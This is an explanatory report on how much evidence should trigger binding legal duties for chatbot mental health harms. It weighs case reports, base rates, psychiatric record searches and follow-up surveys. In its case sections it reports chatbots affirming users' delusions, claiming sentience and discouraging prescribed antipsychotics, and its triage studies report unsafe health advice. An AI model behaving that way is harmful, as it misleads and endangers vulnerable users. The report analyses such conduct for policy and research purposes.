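# What strength of evidence should trigger binding obligations for conversational AI harms

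## What does it mean to trigger a binding obligation?

Conversational AI is software that holds a conversation with a person in ordinary language, typed or spoken. An early example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It picked key words out of a user's sentences and turned them into open-ended questions. Some people used it for emotional support, although Weizenbaum came to oppose using chatbots to treat mental illness. Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to produce fluent replies on almost any subject. Their replies aren't scripted, so a company cannot review everything its chatbot might output before releasing it.

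In surveys cited by Diel, Torous and colleagues in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), between 24% and 48.7% of users turned to an LLM for their mental health. Families, journalists and doctors have linked chatbots to suicides, delusions and attachments that users found hard to break. On a single day in October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that the company called its product safe while the product encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it.

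A *binding obligation* is a legal duty on a company whose breach can bring a penalty, an order or damages. A safeguard that a company adds voluntarily is not binding, because the company can remove it. A legislature can impose a duty on a whole industry in advance, a regulator can impose one on a class of products, and a court can impose one on a single company after somebody has been hurt. Each has to decide how much evidence is enough. Evidence triggers an obligation when it reaches the *evidence threshold*, the strength at which that obligation becomes justified.

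### The products and the harms

Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026), which came out of a workshop at the university's institute for human-centred AI, sorts the products by purpose. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no specific mental health purpose, but people commonly use them for support. Companion chatbots play a character, such as a friend or a romantic partner. Developers build therapy products such as Therabot specifically for mental health care, usually with some clinical testing. Wellness apps such as Wysa offer emotional support but make no medical claims, so they fall outside the rules for medical devices. These categories can overlap. Character.ai, a companion service, has offered a character called Trauma Therapist, and a law that covered only therapy products would not apply to it.

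The dispute is mainly about four harms. The first is suicide and self-harm, where a chatbot may encourage a suicidal user, supply a method or fail to point towards help. The second is *AI-associated psychosis*, which means delusions or other psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen with chatbot use. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that the term is a description, not a formal diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that it arises from a person's existing vulnerability and pattern of use combined with the chatbot's false output and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

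Emotional dependence is an attachment to a chatbot strong enough that the user withdraws from other people or struggles to stop. Researchers don't yet measure it well. Many questionnaires borrow their items from scales for smartphone or social media addiction, and nobody has checked them against clinical assessment. This makes it harder to interpret results such as one survey's finding that 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. The last of the four is unsafe health advice, such as telling someone with a medical emergency that they can wait until tomorrow.

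### What the research covers

A scoping review maps what researchers have published on a subject without grading its quality. In theirs, Diel and colleagues searched five databases, finished in November 2025 and kept 119 papers. They list 22 types of harm, all drawn from the 32 papers that discuss harms in general and report no new data. The list runs from suicide and psychosis to an oversupply of chatbots that leaves users overwhelmed by choice, a worry that one paper raised. Thirteen of the 32 mention data privacy and nine mention high-risk psychiatric cases, but those counts measure how much attention writers give a harm. Diel and colleagues say it is unclear how often the harms occur and how they affect users.

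| Subject | Papers | Main kind of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harms in general | 32 | Discussion without new data |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 test chatbot replies to invented patients |
| Cognitive overreliance (leaving one's thinking to the chatbot) | 15 | Mixed, with five correlational studies and three experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 correlate questionnaire answers from one point in time |
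| AI-associated psychosis | 7 | Six are discussion; one tests chatbot replies |

The evidence is weakest for the most serious harms. The reviewers judged cognitive overreliance to be the best-supported harm, where experiments found that people performed worse after handing a task to a chatbot. That does harm students, but the lawsuits are mainly about other harms. The review also deliberately excluded research on benefits, so it cannot show that chatbots do more harm than good.

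### Kinds of evidence, and how they mislead

A *case report* describes one affected person and a *case series* describes several. Neither has a comparison group. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions of grandeur. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages, some suggesting that she had supernatural powers. A report on ten such patients would be a case series.

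A *cohort study* follows people with different exposure and compares how often an outcome occurs. Researchers might follow heavy and light users of a companion app for a year, say, and count psychiatric admissions in each group. A *randomised trial* assigns the exposure by chance, so that the groups differ systematically only in that exposure. In a trial with 981 participants that Diel and colleagues summarise, the condition that researchers assigned had no significant effect, while people who used chatbots of their own accord showed a higher risk of problematic use. Only the null result has the protection of random assignment, since the keen users picked their own exposure. (Elsewhere in the review the same team write that they identified no randomised trials of harm, which is hard to square with this one.)

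Such trials will stay scarce for the most serious outcomes because researchers may not deliberately expose people to something they suspect is harmful. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), written for US judges, explains that most studies of harm in human populations are observational for this reason.

Observed harms need to be compared with a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs in a population regardless of exposure. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. About 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would then die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress, but it gives no figure for similar people who do not use ChatGPT. *Relative risk*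 is the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. If 30 in 10,000 heavy users developed delusions in a year, against 20 in 10,000 non-users, the relative risk would be 1.5.

A raised relative risk does not by itself show that chatbots cause harm. *Confounding* is a false or distorted association produced by a third factor that affects both exposure and outcome. For example, loneliness may make people more likely both to use chatbots and to become depressed, so users would look more depressed even if chatbots had no effect. *Reverse causation* occurs when the supposed outcome causes the exposure. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents at two points in time. Its results fit this pattern, since anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

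Lawyers also distinguish *general causation*, whether a product can cause a kind of harm at all, from *specific causation*, whether it caused this person's harm. Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, addresses general causation, as Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) point out in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), for example, accuse OpenAI of negligence that led to a 15-year-old's death. A court could accept that chatbots sometimes contribute to suicide and still have to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to this one.

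Competing causes make that second step hard. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. They attribute the manic episode itself to a substance he had taken, and how much the chatbot added is unknown.

### Three questions that often merge

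Arguments about chatbot rules tend to conflate three questions: whether the product behaves badly, whether that behaviour injures people, and whether the proposed rule would reduce the injury. People regularly present evidence on one of these questions as if it answered another.

Bad behaviour is the easiest to study because researchers need only a chatbot and a set of prompts. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 case descriptions written by clinicians and asked how urgently each patient needed care. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), all from two medical scenarios, the tool recommended a medical evaluation within 24 to 48 hours rather than immediate care. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes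 measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test forced the chatbot to choose a letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. In that paper's own tests, more natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points.

The objection weakens the 52% figure, but it applies less to another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' results. For a suicidal patient who had thought about taking pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms and in none of 16 when it added normal laboratory results. Both prompts used the same letter format. Failures also occurred in other products. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), which also used a four-letter scale, counted 23 responses that rated a psychiatric emergency as less urgent than it was, all with high stated confidence.

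None of this measures injury. A user may ignore a bad reply, and Diel and colleagues found no research on whether inappropriate replies go on to damage users' mental health. The gap between a model's output and the outcome for its user can be very wide. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study in which 1,298 people tried to work out what was wrong in invented medical scenarios. Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than a control group who used search engines or their own knowledge. Users often left out symptoms or failed to take up a correct suggestion. The percentages will not carry over to current products, because the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old now and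 nobody in the study was ill, but the effect on users still needs to be measured separately from the model's performance.

The most common rule, which several states have adopted, requires chatbots to remind users that they are not human, and it may not work. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, reports from interviews at the research institute Data & Society that users already know this and find comfort in the conversation anyway. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo go further in an opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee summarises in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They argue that a reminder could deepen the distress of an isolated person who feels supported only by the chatbot. They base this on related studies rather than a trial of reminders, and they think well-timed reminders might still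 help. A legislator could therefore be right that chatbots injure people and still pass a rule that does not reduce the injuries.

### Obligations from lightest to heaviest

The duties that governments can impose differ greatly in what they cost companies and users. In rough order of burden:

1. **Report incidents.** The company counts serious events and tells a public body. California, for example, will require annual figures on crisis referrals from July 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).
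2. **Disclose or warn.** The company tells users that the chatbot is not human, or that it carries particular risks.
3. **Refer users in crisis.** The product must detect signs of suicidal thinking and direct the user to a crisis line or another human service.
4. **Change the design.** The company must remove features that foster dependence, such as prompting a child to return for companionship, which a Washington law will cover from January 2027, as Tech Policy Press' *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety* describes.
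5. **Restrict minors.** The company must keep children away from some or all of the product, which usually means checking the age of adults too.
6. **Withdraw the product.** Nobody may use it, including people whom it helps.

The order is only approximate, since a deep redesign can cost a company more than an age limit. Still, there is an old argument for requiring stronger evidence for obligations further down the list. *More or less precaution?*, a 2013 European Environment Agency chapter, quotes the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who in 1965 was willing to restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight evidence", because little harm would follow if the suspicion proved wrong. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they liked. David Gee, who wrote the chapter, adds that people who call evidence inconclusive seldom say whether they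 mean inconclusive for a warning label, a cheap reduction in exposure or a ban.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007) includes a similar idea in its "intervention ladder", where more intrusive policies need stronger justification and a policy without robust evidence should come with a programme to gather it. *Snakes and ladders* argues that the ladder is likely to produce bad decisions. Even if that overstates the problem, the ladder can make a light duty for chatbots look safe to impose merely because it is light. The reminders show that such a duty may be useless or harmful.

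The duties also require different kinds of evidence. A reporting duty needs little more than a reasonable suspicion, and it would produce some of the data that, as Stanford HAI observes, is now held largely by the companies. Product tests can justify a duty to make a crisis banner appear reliably, if there is some reason to think referrals help. A duty to withdraw a product needs good evidence of injury and some idea of where the users would go. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who described something like the death of a loved one. Some of them tried to recreate the lost companion on another chatbot.

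## What can case reports show about chatbot harm?

The first evidence of a new harm usually comes from individual cases. Drug safety specialists call such evidence a *safety signal*, which suggests a possible harm and deserves investigation but does not prove anything. Regulators have sometimes withdrawn drugs on little more than this. For chatbots, doctors have published a small number of cases of AI-associated psychosis, and journalists have reported many deaths and breakdowns. These cases show fairly clearly that chatbots have given dangerous replies to people who were ill, but it is much harder to show that chatbots made them ill.

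### What doctors have described

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first cases in the psychiatric literature. The patient was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no history of psychosis or mania. After a long shift that left her 36 hours short of sleep, she began using GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. She wanted to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

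ChatGPT's early replies included a warning that it could never replace the woman's brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. She kept pressing through another sleepless night and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". Its later replies described "digital resurrection tools" and included the reassurance "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could talk to her brother.

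Pierre and colleagues read the logs and concluded that the chatbot clearly helped her delusions form. They also note that a prescription stimulant, lack of sleep, an existing mood disorder and what she called a longstanding tendency to magical thinking could have contributed. In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, the Columbia neuropsychiatrist Amandeep Jutla, who was not involved in her care, considers the chatbot unlikely to have been the sole cause.

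The 13-year-old girl in London had even more risk factors besides the chatbot. Aquilina reports that she had a history of anxiety, low mood and suicidal thoughts, and a family history of mood disorders. She arrived with a low fever after a week of total insomnia, and she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. About two months later she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, which causes manic episodes in people who have never used a chatbot. The chatbot may still have contributed by keeping her awake. She recalled staying up at night for five hours talking to it, and lost sleep can help set off mania. If so, a limit on night-time use might have helped her more than a filter on what the chatbot could write.

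Shah and Morrin had good reason to attribute their patient's mania mainly to drugs. At a recreational event he had taken about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and he then slept about five hours in six nights. The transcript is still alarming. When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". Its replies also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic doctors had just prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he declined it.

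A chatbot could do harm by interfering with treatment for an illness it did not cause. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. He called it Noah (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*). Its replies supported his fear that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip his medication. He improved after doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, although they also taught him about his illness and helped him spend more time with other people.

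In one case, psychosis came before the heavy chatbot use. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible in general that vulnerable people are drawn to intensive chatbot use, which then makes their condition worse. They also mention a man with no psychiatric diagnosis who used ChatGPT for his son's assignment and, over three weeks, became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking formula. His case looks more like a new illness, but it comes from the news, and Pierre and colleagues point out that a journalist can easily miss an undiagnosed disorder or a drug that a careful clinical history would find.

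*Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* describes a standard scale for grading such cases in drug safety, from the WHO's drug monitoring centre in Uppsala. A reaction that follows a drug within a reasonable time is "probable" if nothing else explains it and "possible" if something else might. If the scale were applied to chatbots as well as drugs, the cases of the woman who looked for her brother, the girl in London and the man who took mushrooms would all be "possible".

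### Which cases reach the public

Most of the cases that legislators hear about come from the news. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched Google News and found 71 articles about 36 separate cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 concerned a suicide. It would be a mistake to infer that more than half of chatbot-related crises end in suicide. The team counted articles, so a death that ten outlets covered counts ten times. (Their abstract calls the 61 "cases", which can't be right when there were only 36.)

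Lawsuits also affect which cases people hear about. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues observe that a lawsuit gives journalists a story, a named company and often a transcript. People who recover after a bad week rarely make the news, nor do people who called a doctor because a chatbot suggested it.

The 71 articles mostly lack the medical details that would help to judge causation. In 38, the person's psychiatric history was unknown or unreported, and only four explicitly offered another explanation for what happened. Police or medical records were the main evidence in just one. ChatGPT featured in 51 articles and Character.ai in 10, but these counts don't show which product is more dangerous because they don't account for how many people use each.

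Headlines can overstate the evidence further. Harrison Dupré's *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (2026) says in its full headline that the products "appear to be causing" serious psychological harms, but its opening sentence says only that heavy use "can be linked to" severe outcomes. Academic reviews can also overstate the evidence. Abesadze and colleagues write of 35 clinical cases, but their list includes a survey of 1,004 students, opinion articles and the media review by Chung and colleagues, so 35 is the number of publications.

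Selection can also hide harm. Doctors may not ask about chatbots, and *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients who admit to using one do not disclose what they wrote to it. The number of known cases could greatly overstate or understate how many people chatbots have hurt.

### How many deaths would happen anyway?

The worldwide suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, according to WHO figures in IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), from the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Rounding to 9, suppose that a billion people use chatbots and that they are as likely to die by suicide as anyone else:

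1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000 deaths a year

That base rate comes to nearly 250 deaths a day. If chatbots raised users' risk by 10%, another 9,000 people would die every year, but nobody could detect the increase by counting deaths in the news. If chatbots instead lowered the risk by 10%, the news might look much the same, because journalists don't report deaths that didn't happen.

The 90,000 is a rough figure. Men die by suicide at more than twice the rate of women (12.3 against 5.6 per 100,000), and rates differ by age and country, so the expected number depends on who the users are. A researcher trying to show a raised rate would have to allow for these differences. But no plausible correction would bring the expected deaths close to the 36 cases in the media review, some of which weren't suicides.

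Timing is also weaker evidence of causation than it seems. Twenty of the articles that Chung and colleagues coded reported an outcome within 48 hours of chatbot use, but anyone who uses a chatbot every day will have used it within 48 hours of everything that happens to them. Suicidal people also write about suicide, so some would leave distressing conversations even if every reply had been harmless. But a reply that encourages suicide or supplies a method is direct evidence that the product behaved dangerously, and that evidence does not depend on a count of deaths.

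The same reasoning applies to the estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. Shah and Morrin put the first figure at 560,000 people a week. With the same number of users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million.

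These numbers measure distress among users, and there is no matching figure for non-users, so they don't show how many people chatbots have harmed. The weekly totals can't be added up over a year, because the same person may appear in many weeks. They also can't be compared with counts from health records, such as the 28 patients in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, who were already receiving mental health care.

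The estimates also include false alarms. OpenAI explains that a system sensitive enough to catch rare conversations will flag some harmless ones, and warns that its figures may change materially. In a hypothetical group of a million users, 500 show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 of the other 999,500, an error rate of only about 0.03%. The company would then report 700 people, or 0.07% of users, and three in seven of them would have been flagged by mistake.

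The estimates are still useful for judging how many people unsafe replies could reach. If 1.2 million people a week discuss suicidal plans with ChatGPT and one in a hundred of them gets an unsafe reply, that is 12,000 people a week. This is a reason to require safe replies to suicidal users, whatever made them suicidal.

### When a case can be enough

*Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) describes drug reactions that a doctor can prove from a single patient. If a kidney stone consists almost entirely of a drug, the drug must have caused it or at least played a major part. If a patient develops an infection after a live vaccine, a laboratory can check whether the microbe is the one in the vaccine. Aronson and Hauben add that researchers would still need formal studies to find out how large the risk is.

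Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, ask a similar question about treatments that work. In one of their examples, a child has had a bead stuck in a nostril, for two hours in their calculation. The mother closes the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes loose within ten seconds. Two hours contain 720 periods of ten seconds in which nothing moved. Counting half an event for that time, to avoid dividing by zero, the rate with treatment divided by the rate without it is:

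1 / (0.5 / 720) = 1,440

One suggested rule is that a ratio above 10 very probably reflects a real effect if the probability of a chance result is below 1%, because confounding seldom produces a difference that large. This reasoning applies to harms as well as benefits.

A case report about a chatbot could therefore be convincing if the outcome almost never occurs without chatbot use, if the symptoms stopped when the person stopped using the chatbot and returned when they started again, or if investigators could trace how the chatbot caused the harm.

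Suicide, mania and delusions are plainly too common to pass the test of rarity. Delusions about AI don't pass it either, because delusions tend to draw on the technology around the patient, and one about ChatGPT may be an old illness with a new theme. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who believed that social media platforms or smartphones were reading their thoughts.

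The bead calculation is misleading here. The woman who looked for her brother had lived for 26 years, or about 4,750 two-day periods, without psychosis. The formula therefore gives a ratio of about 9,500 for two days of heavy chatbot use, but it gives the same ratio for two days without sleep or anything else that was new that week. The formula works for the bead because the bead would otherwise have stayed where it was. Glasziou and colleagues themselves warn that single cases mislead when a condition fluctuates, as depression does. The timing of a suicide or a first psychotic episode is even harder to predict.

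They also point out that non-randomised evidence badly misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where relative risks were only around 2. If chatbots doubled the suicide rate among a billion people, there would be 90,000 extra deaths a year, but the effect would still be too small for individual cases to establish.

#### Stopping and starting again

Doctors call it *dechallenge* when they withdraw a suspected cause and *rechallenge* when the patient is exposed to it again. The woman's history resembles both, but her medication and sleep changed along with her ChatGPT use. Her delusions cleared in hospital, where doctors had also stopped her stimulant and given her antipsychotics and a drug for sleep. The delusions came back three months later, after she had resumed using ChatGPT. By then her psychiatrist had also taken her off the antipsychotic and restarted the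 stimulant, and she had lost sleep again while travelling by air.

By the time of her relapse, ChatGPT had also moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues report that her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. If her delusions depended on encouragement, she should have been less likely to relapse. The chatbot may still have contributed to the first episode, but the relapse is poor evidence that it did.

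The man who took mushrooms had a care plan that read "no ChatGPT", and he recovered. But he was also in hospital, sleeping properly and, for a while, taking olanzapine, so his recovery doesn't show whether avoiding the chatbot helped. No ethical doctor would send a recovered patient back to the same chatbot to see whether the symptoms returned, and such a rechallenge is impossible after a suicide.

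#### Tracing the mechanism

A case of poisoning comes closest to showing a traceable mechanism. *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a 60-year-old who, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic. He arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and later began to hallucinate. Bromide poisoning explains the psychosis well. The link between ChatGPT's replies and his decision to take bromide is weaker, though a log of the conversation could strengthen it. The case supports a duty to prevent dangerous health advice, but it does not show that conversation alone can make somebody psychotic.

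The usual proposed mechanism for AI-associated psychosis is a loop in which the chatbot affirms a strange belief, the user grows more certain of it, and the next reply affirms a stronger version. Abesadze and colleagues call this a "delusional feedback loop" and present it as a hypothesis. Unlike a drug that can be found in a kidney stone, the loop leaves no physical trace in the body. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* distinguishes several roles that a chatbot might have: setting off new symptoms, amplifying early ones, helping to write the delusional story, or simply being the subject of the delusion. The difference matters to legislators because changing the chatbot's replies would not prevent a delusion in which the chatbot is only the subject.

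Refusal of treatment is easier to trace to a chatbot, since the chat log records the advice and the patient may give it as his reason. However, the man who declined olanzapine in the emergency department accepted it on the ward, then refused it again weeks later, after his care plan had restricted chatbot use. ChatGPT's advice was therefore probably not his only reason.

### What chat logs add

A complete log records what the chatbot and the user each wrote, and in what order. It is more reliable than memory, especially the memory of someone who was psychotic. The woman's log contains ChatGPT's warnings as well as its encouragement, and shows her pressing for more. The man's transcript includes some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not quitting his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin found no sign in it that he had asked for flattery, but they note that he could have done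 so in a separate chat they never saw. One conversation may therefore not be enough to judge why a chatbot behaved as it did.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and 69 of their messages expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. That last figure is damning evidence of how the products behaved towards these users, but weak evidence that the behaviour made them ill, because the participants came largely from a support group and well-known news stories, and the study had no comparison group. If chatbots also claimed sentience in a fifth of their messages to equally heavy users who had stayed well, such claims would not explain who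 fell ill, whereas the suspicion would be much stronger if the share were 2%.

Even a perfect log can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, and a court faces the same problem when a family sues over a death. The man who took mushrooms later put the same prompt into a different model and got a reply suggesting that he speak to a doctor or another health professional. A safer reply was evidently feasible, which is much of what a legislator needs to know before requiring one. It is unclear whether such a reply would have helped him, because by his own account he had started ignoring all advice from his family, friends and doctors.

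## What have studies of patients and users over time found?

Researchers need to compare users with similar non-users to find out what would have happened without the chatbot. Two teams have searched the records of psychiatric patients, and several others have followed users for months. These studies cover many more people than the case reports. But neither record study compared users with non-users, and the follow-up studies mostly measured loneliness and well-being rather than psychosis or suicide.

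### What psychiatric records contain

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center began the larger record study after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI. Among 215,712 people who had received mental health care, they found 73 with a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI. In 28 of the 73, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis, and the team classed these cases as AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use. The remaining 17 had used AI harmlessly, for example to look up recipes.

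The 28 make up 0.013% of the patients, or about one in 7,700. The team writes that this "converges with" OpenAI's estimates, but the closest estimate, 0.01%, is a share of messages rather than people. The 0.013% depends heavily on the denominator, which includes people in treatment for any mental health problem, whether or not they had ever used a chatbot. If one patient in 20 had a psychotic disorder, the 28 would be about 0.26% of those patients.

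Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the patients with harmless use and 29% of those who only had delusions involving AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Doctors probably also ask more questions when somebody first becomes psychotic, so they may simply record chatbot use more often in these patients. If people are more vulnerable early on, a rule that protected only people with a diagnosis would miss many of those at risk. But most of the 17 had had psychiatric problems before. Because 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication, at least 14 of the 17 must have done so. The team judged that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

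Twenty-four of the 28 cases entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy, in May 2024. The months after the release make up about 57% of the search period, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. The model could explain the eight extra cases, but many more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had begun to hear about AI psychosis. The notes identify ChatGPT as the product in only 15 of the 28 cases, so some of the 24 patients may never have used GPT-4o.

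Bergson and colleagues call their work a cohort study, but it can't give a relative risk. For that, they would need to know how many of the 215,712 patients used chatbots, and how often psychosis began or worsened among users and among non-users, whatever the doctors thought had caused it. Suppose psychosis worsened in 2% of users and 2% of non-users. The relative risk would be 1, but the notes could still contain 28 cases in which a chatbot seemed to have made things worse.

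The count is also uncertain because doctors don't always hear about chatbot use or write it down. If they recorded it in one harmful case out of ten, the true number would be 280. The count could also be too high, because doctors may blame a chatbot when heavy use is a symptom. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania and don't cause it.

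Aarhus University's *New research* summarises a similar search in Denmark by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, who checked the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings. The terms appeared in the records of 126 patients, and for 38 of them the notes were compatible with a harmful effect of chatbot use. Eleven of the 38 had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. The 38 are 0.07% of the patients, about five times the share at Vanderbilt, but the Danish team counted every kind of psychiatric harm. For delusions alone the share is 0.02%, and with only 11 cases the remaining difference could easily be chance.

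The same search found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as making sense of their symptoms. Nobody measured how much better or worse any of these people became, so subtracting 32 from 38 would not show the net effect.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish work, thinks there are many more cases than the 38 it found. He accepts that his study doesn't show a direct causal link, but argues that there is already enough evidence to stop leaving safety to the companies. These positions are compatible because some obligations need much less evidence than others. The records are a good reason for doctors to ask psychotic patients about chatbots, and perhaps for requiring companies to look for such cases. But legislators can't use them to estimate how many psychotic episodes a rule would prevent.

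### What happens to users over a year

In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a one-time survey of 20,847 people, daily AI users had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression. This could be because depression leads people to use AI more, and surveying the same people again helps to show which came first.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how far they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. None of the three initial measures had a significant direct association with well-being a year later. The coefficient for intensity was −0.03, so a user one standard deviation above the average in intensity would score 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being.

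The direct association between early chatbot use and later well-being may understate harm, because the statistical model held constant how much people were using the chatbots at the second survey. If early use harms people by leading them to use chatbots more later, that harm would appear in the indirect association instead. The team did find small indirect associations, in which heavier early use predicted heavier later use, and heavier later use was associated with lower well-being. The indirect coefficient was −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 for the other two measures.

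They found another indirect association through time spent with other people. Users who were one standard deviation higher in intensity at the follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives the size of the indirect association:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Even if chatbots caused all of this, it would be a very small effect on the average user. (An average can still hide serious harm to a few people.)

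There are good reasons to doubt that chatbots caused it. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Suppose a user loses their job in month eight, becomes depressed, stops seeing friends and starts spending evenings with a chatbot. The survey would show heavy use, little company and low well-being, just as it would if the chatbot had displaced the friends. They also asked about time with people only in that survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. A stronger design would measure chatbot use first, time with people some months later and well-being later still.

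The study also lost 63% of its participants, largely because they had left Prolific, the website where the team recruited them. Those who came back had been less happy at the start and had used the chatbots less intensively. The team adjusted for this with a Heckman correction, which takes into account how likely each person was to return, but it can't fully account for factors that nobody measured. Suppose that 100 heavy users joined, and that half became happier and half less happy. If 20 of the happier users and 40 of the less happy ones answered the second survey, two-thirds of those who came back would have become less happy, compared with half of all who joined. Dropout could also make harm look smaller than it was, if people in crisis stopped answering surveys.

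Other follow-up studies have had mixed results. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in four Western countries four times over a year, at four-month intervals. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. People who felt emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used them more for social purposes tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling disconnected.

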